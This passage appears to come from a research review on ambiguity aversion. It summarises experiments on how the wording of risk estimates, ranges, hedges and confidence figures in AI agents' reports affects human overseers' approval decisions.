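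The pattern implies that the overseer will be too cautious about plan B, which has a small chance of data loss. Suppose instead that the old database has crashed and the agent offers two rescue attempts, one with a known 75% chance of losing the data and one with a chance somewhere between 70% and 90%. The insensitive overseer who treated plan B's 8% like a known 25% would, by the same formula, treat the second attempt's vague 80% like a known 68%. That overseer would therefore choose the second attempt, although the first is safer on the best estimates.

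Rewording the report should not change either prediction. An 8% chance of losing the data is also a 92% chance of keeping it, and people tend to avoid vague odds for both unlikely losses and likely gains. An 80% chance of losing the data is also a 20% chance of saving it, and people tend to seek vague odds for both likely losses and unlikely gains. If overseers follow this pattern, vague odds will lead them to refuse too many fairly safe actions in routine work and accept too many dangerous ones once something has gone wrong.

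### How well the pattern replicates

Kocher and colleagues tested all four cases with the same procedure, assigning about 72 people to each. In the cases with a 10% chance, the bags held up to ten colours instead of two. People in the loss cases started with €20 that they could lose.

| Known chance in the comparison | Expected attitude | Chose the vague bag, everyone | Chose the vague bag, without near-neutral people |
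|---|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of winning €20 | avoid | 39% | 15% |
| 10% chance of winning €20 | seek | 58% | 71% |
| 50% chance of losing €20 | seek | 48% | 65% |
| 10% chance of losing €20 | avoid | 63% | 28% |

Among people with a clear attitude, the pattern appeared in all four cases. But these groups had only 17 to 26 people, because between 63% and 78% of participants in each case were close to neutral. With everyone included, the pattern reverses in the last row, which is the case most like the choice between plans A and B. In that case, only 7 of the 25 people with a clear attitude chose the vague bag, but 39 of the other 48 did. Indifferent people would probably have split more evenly, which suggests that many of the 48 slightly preferred the vague risk.

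An overseer who approves a plan usually expects a benefit and a small chance of harm. The closest case that Kocher and colleagues tested was a bet with a 10% chance of losing €10 and a 90% chance of winning €10, and the result depended on how they asked the question. When people made a single choice between this bet and a version with vague odds, 58% took the vague version, which is not clearly different from an even split. But when the experimenters varied the known chance of losing, the median person treated the vague bet like one with a known 12% chance of losing, a small but statistically significant sign of aversion.

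A much larger study produced a different result for small losses. L'Haridon, Vieider and colleagues (2018), in *Off the charts*, ran the same experiment with 2,939 students in 30 countries. The students put a cash value on bets involving two urns. The transparent urn held eight balls numbered 1 to 8. In the opaque urn, some numbers might be missing and others repeated. For gains, the average student in every country was averse to ambiguity. Across the whole sample, avoiding the opaque urn was worth about 8 percentage points of the chance of winning. For losses, it was worth only about 3 points.

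The students' aversion to ambiguity varied with likelihood in the direction that the fourfold pattern implies. In a straight-line fit to their answers, avoiding ambiguity was worth about 2 points when the chance of winning was 1/8 and about 15 points when it was 7/8. For losses, the value fell from about 7 points when the chance of losing was 1/8 to zero when it was 7/8. So the students avoided vague odds when the chance of loss was small, unlike Kocher and colleagues' full sample. But they did not clearly seek vague odds in any of the four cases.

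Differences in method may explain part of the disagreement. The students could not choose their winning numbers, so some may have suspected that an urn was rigged, although a pilot study found that letting people choose made no difference. They also valued the two urns in separate parts of the experiment. The sums were also small, and l'Haridon and colleagues cite later work in which people began to seek vague odds for unlikely gains only after the experimenters doubled the stakes.

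Baillon and Bleichrodt (2015), in *Testing Ambiguity Models through the Measurement of Probabilities for Gains and Losses*, found the full fourfold pattern in two experiments with bets on stock indices, so the pattern is not limited to urn experiments. Taken together, these studies give more support to the idea that attitudes to ambiguity change with likelihood than to the idea that people come to like ambiguity. An overseer who grows less cautious about vague odds as the chance of harm rises would fit nearly all the results, while one who is attracted to a large risk with vague odds would fit only some of them.

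### Comparing two options or judging one

Ellsberg's bettors saw both urns, which may have caused much of their caution. In *Ambiguity Aversion and Comparative Ignorance*, Fox and Tversky (1995) asked 141 Stanford undergraduates how much they would pay for a ticket worth $100 if they correctly guessed the colour of a poker chip drawn from a bag. One bag held 50 red and 50 black chips, and the other held 100 red and black chips in an unknown mixture. One group priced tickets for both bags, a second priced only the ticket for the known bag, and a third only the ticket for the unknown bag.

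| | Known bag | Unknown bag |
|---|---|---|
| Same people priced both bags | $24.34 | $14.85 |
| Different people priced each bag | $17.94 | $18.42 |

The gap of more than nine dollars disappeared when people could not compare the bags. Comparing them seems to have raised the price of the known bag by about $6.40 and lowered the price of the unknown one by about $3.60. The groups were small, so the exact split is uncertain, but part of what looks like a dislike of vague odds may be an extra liking for clear ones.

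Fox and Tversky argued that people lose confidence in a bet when they compare their limited knowledge with a clearer case or with people who know more. They called this the *comparative ignorance hypothesis*. A bag with an unknown mix of red and black chips looks like an even chance when people consider it on its own.

Later experimenters found that separate evaluation weakens ambiguity aversion but does not reliably remove it. Clare Chow and Rakesh Sarin reported in 2001 that people paid less for unknown bets even when they saw only one kind of bet, though the gap was wider when they saw both. The students in 30 countries also showed aversion without a direct comparison, but each had valued the transparent urn before reaching the opaque one and could have remembered it. L'Haridon and colleagues therefore regard their figures as a lower bound.

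If the effect carries over to approvals, an overseer who sees plans A and B on the same screen should be more reluctant to approve plan B than one who sees plan B alone. But an overseer who sees only plan B may miss a safer alternative. They might also compare plan B with a routine job they remember, whose failure rate is well known, so showing one plan at a time would not guarantee that they judge it on its own.

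### Knowing the subject

Chip Heath and Amos Tversky found in 1991 that people sometimes prefer their own vague judgement to known odds. In one experiment, participants answered general-knowledge questions and gave the probability that each answer was right. They then chose between betting on their answer and betting on a lottery with the same probability of winning. People who felt knowledgeable about a subject tended to bet on their answers, while people who felt ignorant preferred the lottery. Heath and Tversky called this the *competence effect* and suggested that it comes from credit and blame, because an expert who wins can take credit for knowing the answer, while a novice who wins just seems lucky and one who loses looks foolish.

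Judging a range from an AI agent is a little different, because the overseer did not produce the estimate. A database engineer might still feel able to judge whether plan B's true figure is near 2% or 14%, and so be more comfortable with the range than a manager who has never moved a database. This would be useful if the engineer could tell, but people can feel competent without being calibrated. In Heath and Tversky's design, people favoured their own answers over equally good lotteries.

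Lotito and colleagues tried to test whether familiarity with current events affects attitudes to ambiguity. They assigned 133 students in Rome to bets on COVID-19 cases, football matches or government borrowing costs, and each student bet on both an Italian and a French version. In the COVID-19 group, more than 95% of the students said they knew more about Italy's figures than France's. Yet the median aversion index was 0.03 for both countries, and the researchers found no reliable difference in insensitivity either. This group had only 42 students, so the study could easily have missed a small effect. The students also felt more emotionally involved in the Italian events, which may have offset any advantage from knowledge.

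Lotito and colleagues found that students in their three groups were generally more averse to ambiguity in Ellsberg's urn than in the real events, but less sensitive to likelihood when judging the events. An urn may therefore be a poor guide to how people will respond to a practical risk. Someone who refuses to bet on the urn may accept vague odds about a football match, but react too little to how likely a win is.

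### Physicians and insurers

In April 2020, Gao, Huang and colleagues tested 127 US physicians, who deal with uncertainty every day, and 130 other adults (*Are physicians rational under ambiguity?*, 2024). Participants chose between $10 with a known probability and $10 if a particular event occurred. Some events concerned the Dow Jones stock index, and others the daily number of new COVID-19 cases, such as a rise of more than 10%.

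Both groups were modestly averse to ambiguity, with no detectable difference between them. Insensitivity was much stronger. The researchers' estimates imply these averages, where 1 would mean treating every event as equally likely:

| | Stock index | COVID-19 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Other adults | 1.05 | 0.86 |

The physicians did better than the other adults on the stock market, but not detectably better on COVID-19. The physicians scored nearly the same on both subjects, so their advantage shrank because the other adults did better on COVID-19 than on the stock market. Gao and colleagues suggest that heavy media coverage may have helped the public.

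At an index of 0.79, expertise can have little effect on a decision. If the physicians' response is linear, this index and their average aversion imply that they would treat an event they considered 10% likely like a known 33% chance, and one they considered 90% likely like a known 50% chance. Overseers who responded this way to an AI agent's ranges would barely distinguish a safe plan from a dangerous one.

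But the experiment did not test medical decisions. Few physicians forecast national case numbers as part of their work, and Gao and colleagues could not recruit enough infectious disease specialists. The physicians were betting for themselves during a stressful month, with no responsibility to a patient. They might respond more sharply to likelihood when judging a familiar treatment.

In a survey Laure Cabantous published in 2007, 78 French actuaries set prices for several risks. Sometimes they had a precise probability of loss. In other cases, experts agreed on a range of probabilities, or each expert gave a precise figure but the figures differed. The actuaries charged more when the probability was uncertain, and most when the experts disagreed.

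In a similar 2011 study by Cabantous and co-authors, US insurers also charged more for uncertain probabilities than for precise ones. For floods and hurricanes, they tended to charge more when experts disagreed than when experts agreed on a range, but for house fires they tended to charge less. So professionals respond to where a range comes from, though not always in the same direction.

An insurer may charge more for an ambiguous risk without disliking ambiguity for its own sake, because a mistaken estimate affects every policy at once, as with repeated runs of plan B. This explains less well why prices differ between disagreement and a shared range, since the highest and lowest estimates are the same in both cases.

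The same distinction could arise with plan B. Its range could come from two checks that both give 2% to 14%, or from one that gives 2% and another that gives 14%. A maxmin overseer who takes the reported limits as given would treat the two cases alike. An ambiguity-averse overseer who follows the smooth model would like plan B less when the checks disagree, if the disagreement made 2% and 14% seem more likely than the figures in between. The second prediction fits the prices for floods and hurricanes, but not those for fires.

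*Aggregating Imprecise or Conflicting Beliefs* (Baillon, Cabantous and Wakker, 2012) also found that people treat disagreement between sources differently from a range the sources agree on, even when the two carry equivalent information. In the experiments, people gave extra weight to sources that expressed certainty. An overseer who consults several forecasts could therefore rely too much on the most confident one, regardless of its record.

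### Stable people, noisy measurements

An overseer who avoids vague odds today may not do so next year. In the Dutch panel, which ran from November 2018 to May 2021, aversion in one of the first three surveys correlated at only about 0.25 with aversion in one of the last three. For insensitivity, the correlation was 0.36. These correlations are similar to those usually found for risk aversion, but they look too low for a lasting trait.

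Much of the change came from errors in people's answers. In a typical survey, 55% of participants contradicted themselves at least once by requiring a higher known chance of winning to give up a bet on a narrow event than to give up a bet on a broader event that included it. For example, someone might value a bet that the index would rise by more than 10% above a bet that it would rise at all. When von Gaudecker and colleagues used repeated surveys to correct for such errors, assuming that errors in different surveys were unrelated, the correlations rose to about 0.95 for aversion and 0.97 for insensitivity. People's underlying attitudes hardly changed, but one short test measures them poorly.

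In one survey, where participants bet on winter temperatures as well as the stock index, aversion also carried over well between subjects. After the correction for errors, people who were more averse to ambiguity about stocks were more averse to ambiguity about the weather by about the same amount. Insensitivity carried over less well, with a coefficient of 0.60. An overseer's dislike of vague odds may therefore extend from one task to another, but their ability to tell likely outcomes from unlikely ones has to be checked on each task.

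In the pooled results from 30 countries, L'Haridon and colleagues' best model used traits such as sex, age and field of study, and explained about 3% of the differences between individuals in ambiguity aversion. A model that allowed each student to respond differently to likelihood still explained only 19% of the remaining variation in answers about gains and about 10% for losses. Similar models of the same students' choices under known risk explained about three quarters. The researchers measured ambiguity aversion by subtracting one cash value from another, which combines the errors in both. They also suspected that choices between completely known and completely unknown urns are too artificial to produce consistent answers.

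Attitudes to ambiguity measured with real events have predicted at least one decision outside the experiments. In the Dutch panel, people classified as ambiguity averse were 23 percentage points less likely to own risky assets than people whose choices were close to expected utility. The gap shrank to 8 points after the researchers accounted for wealth, education, risk aversion and other differences. The bets were about the stock market, so the test closely matched the decision it predicted.

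Evidence from more abstract tests is weaker. Trautmann and van de Kuilen reviewed studies that compared measured attitudes with behaviour outside the laboratory and found mixed results. In a large field experiment in India, Xavier Giné and co-authors found no link between ambiguity aversion and buying insurance. Another Dutch study, which used urns, found some evidence that ambiguity-averse and ambiguity-insensitive people were less likely to own shares, but the result depended on the statistical model. To predict how its overseers will respond to an agent's ranges, a company would probably learn more from a series of realistic approvals with known outcomes than from bets on urns.

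## How words, numbers and ranges in an AI report change what people decide

An AI agent whose best estimate of plan B's chance of data loss is 8% still has to choose how to tell its overseer. It has at least five options:

| Form | Example | What the overseer still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Single number | "an 8% chance of data loss" | whether the estimate is reliable |
| Range | "between 2% and 14%" | where in the range the true figure lies |
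| Verbal phrase | "data loss is unlikely" | what number the phrase stands for |
| First-person hedge | "I'm not sure, but the data should survive" | how much doubt there is |
| No statement | "plan B will move the records" | whether there is any doubt at all |

Whether an AI reports a risk as a word, a number or a range can change both the probability the overseer infers and how vague it seems. An overseer who takes "unlikely" to mean 25% has a reason to prefer plan A, with its known 10% risk, even if they are not averse to ambiguity.

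### Widening a range around a fixed midpoint

Researchers can keep the best estimate steady by widening a range around the same midpoint. They could tell different overseers that plan B's chance of data loss is exactly 8%, 7% to 9%, 5% to 11%, or 2% to 14%, and ask each to choose between plans A and B. If fewer overseers pick plan B as the range widens, the wider range is discouraging them. The researchers would also have to ask for each overseer's best estimate, because a wide range might make the agent seem careless and so raise the estimate. Ambiguity aversion is a likely cause if approvals fall while the estimates stay near 8%, but if the estimates rise with the width, the overseers may just think that plan B is more dangerous.

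When a range is centred near 8%, people may avoid a vague loss because of ambiguity aversion or because ambiguity-generated insensitivity pulls their judgement towards fifty-fifty. At a midpoint of 50%, this pull has no effect, so any response to the range's width should come from aversion. *Ambiguity preferences in intertemporal and risky choice* describes a task centred on 50%, without AI. Participants chose between €5 for certain and a larger uncertain reward, whose chance was either exactly 50% or a range of 38–62%, 25–75%, 13–87% or 0–100%. This design suits a test for aversion, but it can't show how people respond to a vague risk of 8%.

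Researchers who study AI reports have mostly compared formats rather than ranges of different widths. People who rely less on a hedged answer than on a plain one may dislike the vagueness or think the hedged answer is less likely to be right.

### What people take a phrase to mean

The probability is hardest to hold fixed when the report expresses it in words. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, uses "likely" for probabilities from 66% to 100%. In *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, 19 professional forecasters gave figures for "likely" that ranged from 8% to 64%, all below the IPCC's range. The forecasters averaged 48%, and 112 users of avalanche forecasts averaged 50%.

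An AI system that uses probability phrases has to anticipate how people will read them. Maloney, Dal Martello and colleagues (2023), in *Use of Probabilistic Phrases in a Coordination Game*, asked people and GPT-4, an OpenAI model from that year, to turn 23 phrases into probabilities. GPT-4's estimates differed from people's about as much as people's differed from one another, but people's estimates varied less from phrase to phrase. In a medical setting, the fitted line implies that a phrase GPT-4 put at 10% meant about 20% to the typical person, and one it put at 90% meant about 86%.

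Maloney and colleagues also had people and GPT-4 rate how imprecise each phrase was. People's ratings varied between phrases only about 50% to 70% as much as GPT-4's. If a model used an especially vague phrase to signal thin evidence, people might therefore miss the signal, although the experiment tested how GPT-4 reads phrases, not how it chooses them.

### Asking less for "likely" than for 75%

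Bodenberger and Thommes (2025), in *Words or Numbers?*, tested whether a phrase changes decisions even when people read it as intended. They ran an online experiment with 200 people in the UK. In each of five rounds, participants drew a ticket that might win 200 pence. The researchers gave the chance of winning in phrases from IPCC reports to 149 participants and in numbers to the other 51.

Participants then named the lowest price at which they would sell the ticket. A computer made a random offer between 0 and 200 pence and bought the ticket if the offer was above that price. Under this rule, people do best by naming what the ticket is worth to them. Afterwards, those who had seen phrases wrote down the number they thought each phrase stood for.

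For the main comparison, Bodenberger and Thommes kept only the people who translated a phrase into roughly the intended percentage, and matched them with the number group on age and sex. For "likely", this left people who answered between 75% and 80%. The table gives prices in pence. The first two price columns include everyone, and the last column gives the difference after matching.

| Phrase | Number | Average winnings | Price after number | Price after phrase | Matched difference |
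|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exceptionally unlikely | 1% | 2 | 75 | 76 | −3.4 |
| Unlikely | 25% | 50 | 98 | 89 | −10.4 |
| About as likely as not | 50% | 100 | 120 | 109 | −13.9 |
| Likely | 75% | 150 | 154 | 140 | −23.5 |
| Virtually certain | 99% | 198 | 173 | 163 | −6.4 |

Only the matched differences at 50% and 75% were statistically significant, and both estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the 13.9 pence difference starts just above zero.

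Bodenberger and Thommes attribute the lower prices to ambiguity aversion. Someone who translates "likely" as 75% still doesn't know whether the translation is correct, so the probability remains vague. Their explanation fits earlier findings that people avoid vague odds mainly when a gain is fairly likely. It also fits an experiment that Borghans and co-authors published in 2009, in which people named lower prices for bets as the range of possible probabilities widened and the expected payoff stayed the same. Bodenberger and Thommes did not test ranges, but they did hold the perceived probability roughly fixed, which few studies of wording do.

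Some of the gap may have other causes. A person who translated "likely" as 75% might have written 70% on another day. The average translation across the whole phrase group was 69%. In the number group, prices rose by about 1.3 pence per percentage point between 50% and 75%. If the matched people really took "likely" to mean 69%, that would explain about 7 of the 23 pence.

A number also makes the average winnings easy to work out. Three quarters of 200 pence is 150, and prices in the number group peaked there. People who read "likely" had no number to multiply, and their prices were more spread out, with a peak at 100 pence. They may have been guessing more than avoiding vagueness. Participants asked about 75 pence on average for a ticket worth 2 pence, so many seem to have found pricing hard in general. Every ticket offered a gain, so the result may not apply to a phrase about a loss, such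 as "data loss is unlikely".

### Ranges and admissions of doubt around statistics

Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, varied width around a fixed estimate, but in news about official statistics, not in AI reports. In their first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. Some read only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people in the UK. Others also read a range, such as 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or a sentence explaining that the figure could be somewhat higher or lower. The range had no significant effect on trust in the number, while the sentence lowered trust by three quarters of a standard deviation.

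The next experiment used only the unemployment figure. The researchers halved or doubled the range and, in the sentences, replaced "somewhat" with "slightly" or "a lot". With ranges and sentences combined, the size of the stated uncertainty had no significant effect on how uncertain people thought the number was. People trusted the number slightly more when the stated uncertainty was smallest than when it was at its original level, but trust at the highest level did not differ significantly from either. If wider ranges in themselves reduced trust, it should have fallen at each step.

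The ranges may have been too similar for readers to react to the differences. Even the widest extended only about a tenth of the estimate in each direction, while plan B's range extends three quarters of its midpoint either way. Van der Bles and colleagues suggest that, without context, people could not tell whether a range was wide or narrow.

The way a range is written may affect trust even when the range itself stays the same. In a third experiment, people read that unemployment had fallen "by 116,000 (range between 17,000 and 215,000)", "by between 17,000 and 215,000" or "by 116,000 (±99,000)". All three describe the same range. Compared with an article that gave only the estimate, the second and third wordings lowered trust in the number by about a third of a standard deviation. The first lowered it by much less, and the drop was not statistically significant, but the result was too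 imprecise to rule out an equal drop.

Van der Bles and colleagues pooled four experiments and found that a range next to an estimate lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations, while an explicit sentence about uncertainty lowered it by 0.55. The range hardly affected trust in the people who had produced the number. In their test of a live BBC News article with 1,531 readers, adding "between 3.7% and 4.1%" to an unemployment rate of 3.9% made the figure seem less certain but did not detectably change trust. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues surveyed 10,519 people about COVID-19 figures for *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (2023), and found that a range might slightly lower trust in the number but did not affect trust in its source. They compared a range with no range, so they did not test whether the width of the range matters.

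Van der Bles and colleagues link the stronger effect of words to people's dislike of ambiguous statements. But the sentence they tested set no limits on the error, and readers thought the number was more uncertain after reading it than after reading the range. They may have imagined a wider range, or concluded that someone had measured the number badly. The small effects were also on ratings of trust, so they do not show that a range would have little effect on approvals, since a person can trust a weather service's range completely and still cancel a picnic because of it.

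### Hedges in an AI system's answers

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to read answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o, which newer models have since replaced, and estimate the chance that each answer was right. They compared these estimates with the models' confidence, which is the probability each model internally assigned to its answer.

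When people read the models' usual explanations, which stated no level of doubt, they tended to overestimate how often the answers were right. They were also worse at telling right answers from wrong ones than the models' internal confidence was. In a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, the models' internal confidence was higher for the right one about 75% to 78% of the time. People's estimates were higher for the right one only about 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

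Steyvers and colleagues then had the models begin with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". The more confident the phrase, the more likely people thought the answer was to be right. So a hedge lowers people's estimates, and an overseer who relies less on a hedged answer may just be acting on that lower estimate. Longer explanations also raised people's estimates, but didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

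When the researchers looked only at cases where the wording matched the model's internal confidence, people's estimates were more accurate. But their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve, probably because most of them lacked the knowledge to replace an answer they doubted. The experiments used only words, not ranges.

*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) compared a first-person hedge, an impersonal hedge and no hedge. In the study, 404 people answered eight yes-or-no medical questions, and most of these people had help from a fictional AI search engine that was right half the time. In the two hedged groups, the system hedged on four of its eight answers, chosen at random. The answers contained the same information in all three AI groups.

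| Version | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No hedge | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| "It's not clear, but…" | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| "I'm not sure, but…" | 74.8% | 72.8% |

Only the first-person hedge differed significantly from no hedge. People who saw it were also less willing to use the system again than people who saw the impersonal hedge. Comparative ignorance is one possible reason, since "I'm not sure" suggests that someone else might know, while "it's not clear" suggests that nobody does. Kim and colleagues did not test this explanation or vary the width of a range. The hedges also lowered people's confidence in the answers, so the results could be explained by a lower perceived probability that the answers were correct.

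An exploratory analysis suggested that accuracy rose because people accepted fewer of the system's wrong answers. If the system had been right nine times out of ten, the same randomly placed hedges would mostly have fallen on right answers and might have done harm.

The wording of a hedge can greatly affect how often people rely on an answer. Among the many phrases tested in *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on the answer 4% of the time after "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% after "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% after "I'm fairly sure it's" and 92% after "I'm completely sure it's". These differences are much larger than those in Kim and colleagues' experiment, where people could also read the rest of the answer, follow its links and search the internet. The phrases suggest different probabilities, so these figures do not isolate the effect of ambiguity aversion either.

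How strongly people should respond to a hedge depends on how well it reflects the model's confidence. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) describes a score for how closely the firmness of a model's wording matches its internal confidence, where 1 means a perfect match and 0.5 means no relation. Leading models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7, so an overseer who refuses every hedged proposal is acting on a weak signal.

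Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, found that precise descriptions and better placed hedges could help people reject an AI system's mistakes. They had 210 people judge recorded exchanges in which a person described a puzzle piece and an AI system chose one. People who saw only the system's usual messages accepted 78% of its wrong choices. The researchers then added a precise description of the chosen piece to every message and a hedge to the wrong choices, which they had identified in advance. People who saw the revised messages accepted 36% of the wrong choices and 74% of the right ones.

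A real system cannot reliably identify its own wrong choices. When Poelitz and colleagues placed the hedges using the model's own uncertainty, which predicted errors only slightly better than chance, people deferred to the hedges without making better decisions. Again, nobody saw a range. A hedge that appears only on wrong choices is good evidence of an error, so people could have heeded it without being averse to ambiguity.

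### Confidence figures beside an answer

A system can also attach a number to its answer. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared such figures with explanations in two experiments with university students. In both, the AI's answer was right on six questions out of ten. In the first, students had to find the missing panel of a visual pattern. The 20 students without AI help got 24.6% right, while groups of 20 who saw the AI's answer got between 53.5% and 60.5%. Adding a probability for each option, a written explanation or a heatmap made no significant difference.

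The second experiment used logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. Each row of the table covers 20 students.

| Shown with the AI's answer | Correct overall | Followed the AI when it was right | Corrected the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Probability of each option | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |
| Explanation by an expert | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
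| Explanation by the AI | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |

The AI's explanations led to significantly more correct answers than any other format, and the probabilities did no better than the answer alone. One likely reason is that the AI often gave a very high probability to a wrong answer, so the probabilities did little to help students spot its mistakes. An explanation gave them an argument to check. The two formats contained different information, so the result does not show that people handle numbers badly in general. Every probability was a single figure, so the experiments did not test ranges of different widths.

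Explaining an AI's uncertainty may achieve less. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment with about 200 people, who were more confident in their own decisions when the AI's certainty was high than when it was low. But explaining the AI's uncertainty had no detectable effect on their confidence or on how much they said they relied on the system. This comparison did not involve the width of a range either.

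People may also disagree about what a confidence figure measures, even when the figure is precise. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight chatbot users about labels such as "85%". Some took the figure as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the system had already checked its answer. Several switched between meanings during the interview.

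In a survey of 1,000 US chatbot users, 79% thought it was important to know when a chatbot was unsure about health advice. But asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was one of the least common ways they checked its answers. They more often searched online or looked at the sources it gave.

Warren and colleagues then showed 5,151 US adults a screenshot of one chatbot answer, either right or wrong, about gardening, mathematics or medicine. The answer appeared alone or with one of five additions: a high or low confidence label, the same label in a more prominent bubble, a figure of 85% or 30%, links to sources, or sources with a sentence expressing confidence or doubt. Averaged over the formats that expressed confidence, high confidence raised perceived accuracy from 3.62 to 3.77 on a five-point scale, about as much as the answer being right did.

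The type of indicator mattered even less. People trusted answers with a plain high or low label slightly more than answers with a percentage, although most of the interviewees had preferred percentages. If people disliked vagueness, we would expect the opposite. However, the study did not compare ranges of different widths or keep the perceived probability the same across formats. "Low confidence" may suggest a higher chance of being correct than 30%, and "high confidence" a higher chance than 85%, which would explain the difference even if people were indifferent to ambiguity.

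After these first ratings, Warren and colleagues told participants whether the answer was right. The type of indicator then made no detectable difference to trust, but people trusted right answers 1.9 standard deviations more than wrong ones. On average, trust fell more after a high-confidence answer than after a low-confidence one, perhaps partly because it had started higher.

An overseer who approves plan B will usually find out whether the data survived, and that result may soon influence them more than the wording of the report. If they refuse the plan, they will not learn whether it would have worked, so nothing will correct a first impression formed from the wording.

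## Doubt about how reliable the AI system is

An overseer who has seen only a few of an agent's results has to act on its advice without knowing how often the agent is right. Even when the advice is precise, such as a flat statement that a migration will succeed, the agent's accuracy is ambiguous. Economists treat this kind of advice as a *signal*, a message that is more likely in some states of the world than in others. They have run several experiments on signals of unknown accuracy, but most used urns and only a few involved AI.

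### From accuracy to belief

Suppose a migration is equally likely to succeed or fail, and the agent predicts which. Let *q* be the agent's accuracy, meaning the chance that its prediction is right whichever result is coming. By Bayes' rule, the chance of success after the agent predicts success is

0.5*q* / (0.5*q* + 0.5(1 − *q*)) = *q*

So when the odds start out even, the new belief equals the accuracy.

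| Agent's accuracy | Chance of success after it predicts success | Chance of success after it predicts failure |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 20% |
| Between 65% and 95% | between 65% and 95% | between 5% and 35% |

An overseer who follows expected utility and thinks accuracies of 65% and 95% equally likely puts the chance of success at 80% when the agent predicts success and 20% when it predicts failure, as if the accuracy were known to be 80%. A maxmin overseer who stands to lose from a failed migration instead uses the lowest chance of success in each case. This is 65% when the agent predicts success, as if it were 65% accurate, and 5% when it predicts failure, as if it were 95% accurate. If the company approves a migration only when the chance of success is at least 75%, the maxmin overseer will approve when an agent known to be 80% accurate predicts success, but not when the agent's accuracy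 could be anywhere between 65% and 95%.

The calculation changes when the overseer already has a firm opinion. Suppose the overseer thinks the migration has only a 10% chance of failing, and the agent predicts failure. The chance of failure rises to 17% if the agent is 65% accurate, 31% if it is 80% accurate, and 68% if it is 95% accurate. A 30-point range in the agent's accuracy therefore produces a 51-point range in the chance of failure.

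The surprising prediction is also evidence about how accurate the agent is. Because most migrations of this kind succeed, an agent with 65% accuracy would predict failure 38% of the time, and one with 95% accuracy only 14% of the time. An overseer who thought the two accuracies equally likely before the prediction should now think there is a 73% chance that the agent has the lower one. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) shows how this kind of doubt about a source can produce a form of confirmation bias even in people who always follow Bayes' rule. So an overseer who trusts an agent less after an unwelcome warning may not be averse to ambiguity, and may not even be making a mistake.

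More advice does not always resolve doubt about an agent's reliability. In *Asymptotic Learning with Ambiguous Information*, Reshidi, Thereze and Zhang (2025) proved that when a person estimates a quantity from sources of unknown precision and guards against the worst case, the estimate will generally be wrong however much information arrives. They also proved that a little ambiguity about precision can cause a large error. An overseer in this position needs to narrow the range of accuracies the agent might have by comparing its past predictions with what happened, rather than collect more predictions.

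### Weak reactions to uncertain sources

Liang (2025), in *Learning from Unknown Information Sources*, compared people's reactions to sources of known accuracy with their reactions to sources whose accuracy might be either high or low. In the laboratory, people reacted less to the uncertain sources than standard theory predicts, especially when the news was good. The theory says they should treat such a source as if it had medium accuracy. Stock prices reacted in a similar way to earnings forecasts by analysts with no track record, compared with forecasts by analysts who had one, though investors may also have had reason to expect newcomers to be less accurate.

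Liang explains the results by combining aversion with insensitivity to differences in accuracy. Insensitivity weakens the reaction to all news, while aversion further weakens the reaction to good news but strengthens the reaction to bad news. The result is a very weak response to good news and a moderately weak one to bad news. Bao, Duffy and Zhu also found, in *Information Ambiguity, Market Institutions, and Asset Prices*, that people responded more strongly to bad news than to good news when the quality of the news was ambiguous. The difference was largest when people made predictions individually, and smaller in a market where everyone traded at a single price.

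In the thesis version of the work, Liang (2020) found no correlation between avoiding uncertain bets and discounting uncertain sources, which suggests that this aversion is different from the aversion to unknown urns. A company might therefore learn little from an urn test about which of its overseers will discount an unproven agent.

Epstein and Halevy (2023), in *Hard-to-Interpret Signals*, did find an indirect link. In their experiment, a box held either nine red balls and one black or nine black and one red, with equal chances. People chose a colour and could win $20 if a ball of that colour was drawn. The researchers measured each person's matching probability, the known chance of winning that the person found as good as the bet. They then described a second box, made by adding equal numbers of red and black balls to those in the first, and measured the matching probability again for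 each colour that might be drawn from it.

For 60 people, the second box contained five extra balls of each colour. Drawing a ball of their own colour should raise their chance of winning from 50% to 66%, and drawing the other colour should lower it to 34%. Another 69 people knew only that the experimenters had added either no balls or 45 of each colour. Drawing their own colour should raise their chance to 82% if no balls were added, but only to 53% if 45 of each were added.

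Under Bayes' rule, the two later probabilities should average to the original one, because good and bad news are equally likely. A maxmin person facing the uncertain box would instead expect 53% after good news and 18% after bad news, which average about 36%.

| Average after the news, compared with before | Known second box | Uncertain second box |
|---|---|---|
| Lower, as aversion predicts | 20% of people | 32% |
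| About the same | 50% | 32% |
| Higher | 30% | 36% |

The fall in the middle row was statistically significant. About two thirds of it came from people whose average dropped, which suggests some aversion to uncertain signals. But the groups were small enough that the rise from 20% to 32% could easily be due to chance.

The reactions to bad news also fit poorly with a worst-case (maxmin) rule. If the two versions of the uncertain box are equally likely, bad news should lower the chance of winning to about 32%, and someone following the maxmin rule would lower it to 18%. But 64 of the 69 people stayed clearly above 32%. Epstein and Halevy point out that people would react weakly to both kinds of news if they thought the experimenters had probably added the 90 balls. This belief cannot explain a shift in the average, so they based their main test on the average.

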